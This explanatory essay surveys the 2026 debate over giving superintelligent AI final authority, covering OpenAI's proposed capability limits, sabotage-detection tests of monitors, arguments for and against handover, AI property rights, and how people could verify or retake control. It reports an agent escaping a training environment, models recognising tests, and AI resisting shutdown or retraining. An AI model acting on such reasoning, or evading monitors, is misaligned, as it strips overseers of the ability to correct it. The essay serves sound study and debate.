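Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October about what he called the industry's "silent consensus". By this he meant the belief that machines will replace people as the driving force in society and take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people hold this belief because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are Ball's own.

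The belief that a handover is certain can help make it happen. Engineers who hold it have little reason to build systems that people could later take back, and legislators who hear it from every expert have little reason to forbid a handover. But the belief also reflects the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which persists even if people disapprove of it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who said that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that for decades the organisations that gave most of themselves to machines have been the ones that succeeded.

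Nobody has measured how common the belief is. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee would have preferred another outcome, but this one seemed better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. That figure is an impression, not a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when the essay appeared. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has rejected Ball's description.

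The best argument for keeping humans in control is that when people decide badly, as they often do, others can notice and make them stop. Australia took more than three years to stop averaging welfare recipients' incomes, and it stopped because a court could overrule the department. If nobody can overrule the final decision-maker, its first serious mistake may be permanent.

Teslo adds an objection that would apply even to an AI that made no mistakes. It is hard to say what democracy would mean if people no longer chose their society's direction, or how people without work would remain useful to one another. Most people wouldn't want a wise and kind stranger to run their lives, even if the stranger chose better than they did, though someone who cares only about health and comfort may not see the loss.

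### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that all frontier developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

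Unlike most safety rules, which restrict AI that might misbehave, a rule against giving AI final authority would also restrict AI that behaved perfectly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond people's control if it is far beyond their understanding. This is a significant concession from OpenAI, which has spent years trying to align its models.

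OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier, while warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027 (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). A model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

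Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for a rule. But O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 2,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of *e*², or about 7.4, while one that divides it into 1,250 has a perplexity of *e*^1.6, or about 5.0. Regulators could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. O'Shei's other objection, that predicting text well doesn't show what an agent will do with access to other people's computers, is harder to answer.

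The score also doesn't correspond naturally to human ability. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next token. And a developer near the limit would want a worse score, so it could leave out training text that resembles the test. It could then train the model to act as an agent, which can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions.

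OpenAI makes a more promising suggestion, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Evaluators could test this directly by instructing a model to hide sabotage in ordinary work and counting how often the company's monitors and staff find it. Further training could stop if the share of sabotage they find falls below an agreed level. This test would have the usual limits of tests that rely on planted errors.

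The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That's a fair description of the text so far. A trader's limit works because an exchange can refuse the order, but no equivalent body can refuse a training run.

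OpenAI says it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law unless governments approved it, and companies that didn't sign could ignore it. OpenAI's own plans are also in tension with this caution. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

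### The case for handing over

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for the other side in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He discusses several arrangements, which Michael Parekh's newsletter appears to list as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest that the AI's role would range from keeping order and leaving the rest to people ("Night Watchman") to deciding everything ("God").

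Teslo thinks Alexander favours giving AI final authority. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The condition matters because anyone who accepts that the AI wants what is good for people, and understands it better than they do, needs a reason to overrule it. Overruling it would mean choosing a result that is worse for people by the standard they accepted.

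Supporters of giving AI final authority often start with self-driving cars, as Mills reported for Axios in November. They argue that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, and conclude that at some point people will die because humans refused to hand over control.

Another argument for giving AI final authority is that eight billion people can't jointly instruct a superintelligence, so human control may in practice mean that it obeys a president or the board of one company. A fair-minded AI that nobody could command might be safer for everyone else than one that obeys the wrong people. This seems the most serious argument for a handover, because it rests on the same fear of unaccountable power that leads others to oppose one. But it assumes that an AI trained by that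 company would be fair to people outside it.

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of a handover but thinks its opponents have no plan. He says every alternative he knows of is either worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence at all. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. Barak accepts that this would fail at the present pace of AI development and doesn't know a good way to limit that pace. Anyone who wants both superintelligence and human control therefore has to explain how people would control something they can't follow. OpenAI's answer is to stop before AI reaches that point, which is close to Mowshowitz's option of not building superintelligence.

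In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario, the nonprofit AI Futures Project tries to describe a safer route. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

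Under the deal, the two governments forbid the rapid progress that would come from using AI to automate AI research. Data centres that train frontier models must publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, while those that only serve customers keep their privacy. Several companies in several countries may reach similar capabilities, so that no single project gets far ahead. If the deal breaks down, computing equipment built under it is destroyed, for example with a kill switch that the rival country holds.

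Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say the extra decade is partly meant to allow time to solve alignment. Teslo considers the scenario the most concrete account of a handover yet written. However, most of its measures would also suit someone who opposes a handover. Publishing what happens in training centres would provide the inspection that OpenAI's limits lack, and a government could use the ten years to decide against a handover. Above all, the plan needs an agreement between the United States and China that each can verify. So far their leaders have agreed on only one sentence about nuclear weapons, which can't be verified.

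### What Axios reported about Anthropic

In her article, Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. She also described an old company slide, which came out in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic replied that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

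The article also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he told the New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. (That month he also said democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons.) In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving people instructions, and in an essay he considered an economy where AI distributes resources based on what it judges worth rewarding. But he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a general handover.

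Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said that in his essays he constantly stresses the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams doesn't believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have made more explicit remarks. Two of the people Mills quoted against the idea, Altman and Ball, work for OpenAI, a competitor that stands to benefit from the criticism. The unnamed sources may be describing Anthropic accurately, but they can't show what the company would do with a superintelligence.

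According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Dario Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction works for one car, because a city council that lets software drive can still set speed limits, close streets and ban the cars next year.

The distinction between doing a task and holding authority works less well when the tasks add up. Deciding one welfare claim is a task, but software that decides every claim, in a way nobody can change, largely sets the country's welfare policy. Each Robodebt letter likewise completed a single task. A better test than the size or danger of the job would be whether people outside the system still choose its goals, can find out how it pursues them, and could manage without it. A hospital could let AI make nearly every diagnosis and pass that test,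 while a ministry that uses AI only to select policy options might fail.

### Two reasons to worry less

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that society will soon be forced to decide whether to give AI final authority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its abilities on open-ended tasks, which make up most of the work of government. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

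In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as a person in every domain, would produce a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

Much of the evidence supports the view that institutions adopt AI slowly. Medicare's contractor in Ohio and Europe's standards bodies both ran late. But Australia's welfare department expanded Robodebt from a small trial to a national scheme in roughly a year because managers wanted the savings they expected from it. Organisations can adopt AI quickly when it lets them skip a step, even if they are slow to adopt AI that requires them to retrain staff and introduce new procedures.

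Slow adoption of AI also does not by itself protect against a gradual loss of control. It helps if people use the time to build safeguards, but institutions that are slow to adopt AI are slow to do this too, as Australia has been since Robodebt. The Kapoor position therefore supports institutional reform over panic, but it gives little reason to expect that reform will come before control is lost.

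A second reply to the worry is that people will lose power, but that this need not hurt them. Europe's aristocrats, for example, lost most of their relative power after industrialisation. Factory owners overtook them, elected governments taxed their estates, and in Britain the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. But total wealth grew so much that, even with a smaller share of it, their descendants live longer and more comfortably than eighteenth-century dukes, who could lose a child to an infection that antibiotics now cure.

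If AI made the economy 100 times larger and people's share of it fell from 100 to 5 per cent, they would be five times richer. But the example of the aristocrats doesn't explain why anyone let them keep their share. The new rulers were human too. They wanted the same property laws for themselves, married their children into old families, and needed the same food and air. Where a hostile group took power, as in Russia in 1917, aristocrats lost their estates and often their lives.

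Horses are the gloomier comparison. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after engines had taken over their work. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, so they had no claim on the wealth that engines created. People would start with property and votes, as the aristocrats did. Whether they kept that position would depend on who writes and enforces the law, and giving AI final authority would hand that power to AI.

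### Should AI own property?

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personality, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The laws also cover things such as animals and natural features, partly in response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and stop AI from serving as a company's director or manager.

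The practical case for these laws is that denying AI legal personality keeps a human being or an ordinary company responsible. If an AI system could own a business and owe its debts, the company that built it could blame the system when something went wrong, and a court would find nobody to punish. The laws also stop AI from building up wealth of its own.

A company is already a legal person, and in most states its human directors can approve whatever an AI system proposes. The company then owns the property and signs the contracts. The Ohio bill would still allow this as long as the directors were human. Robodebt's software had no legal rights, yet it took control of hundreds of thousands of people's debts because a department had delegated the job to it.

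In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. They have in mind a capable system whose goals differ from people's. People can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to resist before they do. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to act first. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other's promise. The rights are meant to ensure that each side gains more from years of trade than from a fight.

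Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack would be worth 100 to the AI system, trade is worth 10 a year, and the arrangement has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year. The expected value of trade is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 200, so the system gains more by trading than by attacking. A great attraction of the scheme is that nobody has to prove the system trustworthy. The system has to be able to calculate its interests, and people have to keep the agreement.

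The argument that AI systems would gain more from trading with people than from attacking them assumes that the trade stays valuable. If AI systems come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, they will have less to gain from trading with them, and if the gain falls far enough, they could gain more by attacking. Economists reply correctly that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise. But the gain to AI systems may be smaller than the value of the land and electricity that people use.

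Property rights for AI could also bring about the gradual loss of control without any attack or theft. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. After about 34 years, AI systems would own half of all wealth. Wealth on that scale buys political influence. Governments could tax AI owners heavily, cap their wealth or ban their political spending, but each restriction makes trade less valuable to the AI and so weakens its reason to remain peaceful.

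Laws against AI personality address the danger that owners will escape blame for AI that does what they want, which describes every case of failed human review so far. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, are preparing for AI with aims of its own that people can't reliably remove. A legislature could deny personality now and still grant it later, since granting a right later is much easier than taking property back from an AI that can hire better lawyers than the state.

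### Can anyone verify that an AI is trustworthy?

Alexander's argument depends on people being able to establish that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts they ever could. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If evaluators run *n* independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be one in 1,000. A system that made a million decisions a day could make 1,000 bad ones, and a single bad one might be disastrous if it concerned an army or a power grid.

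More trials would shrink that number, but they wouldn't help with a system that behaves well because it knows that people can switch it off. Some models already recognise when they are being tested. People collected all the evidence while they could still switch the system off, and a handover would remove that ability. Employers face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since years of honest work under supervision are only moderately good evidence of what an employee would do if left alone with the company's money.

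Researchers may find better evidence by working out what a system is trying to do from its internal calculations. If that method became reliable, it would weaken this objection a good deal, but it would only show what one system was trying to do at one time. An AI in charge of the world for a century would modify itself or design successors, and people who could no longer follow its work would have to trust its judgement that the successors were safe.

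Supporters can fairly reply that nobody verifies that human rulers are trustworthy either, since voters choose presidents after a few months of speeches. But people can accept weak evidence about presidents because the trust they place in them is limited. Presidents have fixed terms, depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse orders, and eventually die.

The evidence needed before giving an AI final authority depends on how much harm would follow if it proved untrustworthy. Let *B* be the benefit if the AI is trustworthy, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *p* the probability that it is. The handover is worthwhile on average only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*). If people could reverse a bad handover, and the loss were no larger than the benefit, a probability just above 50 per cent would be enough. If the handover were irreversible and the loss were 99 times the benefit, the probability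 would have to be above 99 per cent.

Waiting could also do harm, because AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. That is a strong reason to let AI do medical research but a much weaker reason to give it final authority, since people can use a cure without letting whoever discovered it govern them. Supporters of a handover would have to show which benefits are possible only if nobody can overrule the AI, such as preventing a war that governments want to fight.

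### Could people take control back?

An AI's promise to return power on request adds almost no protection, because an untrustworthy AI would break it and people would rarely need to invoke it with a trustworthy one. Any useful way for people to take power back has to work without the AI's cooperation.

The kill switches in *AI 2040* meet that requirement in theory, because they destroy equipment. They are meant to stop either country from profiting if it breaks the deal, and they would have to work before an AI system learned to disable them. They also remove only the machines. If hospitals, power companies and tax offices had run on those machines for ten years, switching them off could do more harm than the decision that people wanted to reverse. Boudreaux of RAND warned that removal could cause this kind of harm.

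Governments could keep the ability to take authority back by transferring it in pieces and for fixed terms. A country might give an AI system final authority over its electricity supply for three years, after which the authority would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Staff would run part of the network by hand each month, and the authority would not be renewed if they could no longer do so. The country would pay for staff it doesn't need on most days, as it does with reserve soldiers. But the system would have a legislature above it throughout each trial, so even a series of successful trials could not fully test how it would behave without one.

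Governments would also benefit from knowing how far the process has gone. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their development work they have automated. Without such reports, a government might first learn of a handoff inside a company from the company's next product, and would then be deciding about it after the fact.

### Whose consent would count?

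Almost nobody has consented to giving AI final authority. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that AI companies are trying to replace people with machines, which no one has voted for or would vote for. Williams describes a handover as extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei calls for democratic processes but does not say which process could approve a change this large.

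An ordinary election would be a poor way to decide whether to give AI final authority. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, and foreigners who would be just as affected by the decision can't vote. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has long argued for giving real power to randomly selected citizens, has proposed a citizens' assembly. Its members, chosen by lot, would hear from experts on all sides, discuss the question at length and then make recommendations.

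Ireland has shown that a citizens' assembly can succeed on a divisive question. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved the change in 2018 with 66 per cent in favour. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. For an assembly on AI to work, governments, and probably AI companies, would need to commit to obeying a decision not to give AI final authority.

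The membership of a global assembly would be contentious. If organisers chose 1,000 people worldwide in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India and 40 from the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. Estonia would probably have nobody. American politicians would be unlikely to accept the result, but a purely American assembly would have no right to decide for India.

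Few assembly members could judge claims about alignment themselves, so they would also depend on briefings from researchers, many of whom work for the companies that want an answer. If members used AI systems to summarise the evidence, a system with an interest in the outcome could influence what they read. This is agenda control again, and an assembly is especially open to it because its members start with little knowledge of the subject. Organisers could let opponents of a handover choose half of the witnesses and give members time to question the witnesses without AI.

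Suppose 70 per cent of voters favoured giving AI final authority permanently. Minorities usually accept majority decisions because they may win the next vote. No later vote could reverse a permanent handover, so this usual justification for majority rule fails. The other 30 per cent, and everyone born later, would lose their say for good. Requiring unanimity would let any one person block the handover, which would amount to a ban.

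An assembly could much more reasonably approve authority that expires. It could decide which powers AI may hold and for how long, and an assembly of new members could later decide whether to renew them. People who lost the first vote would have a real chance of winning the second if the institutions could still operate without the AI when the term ended.
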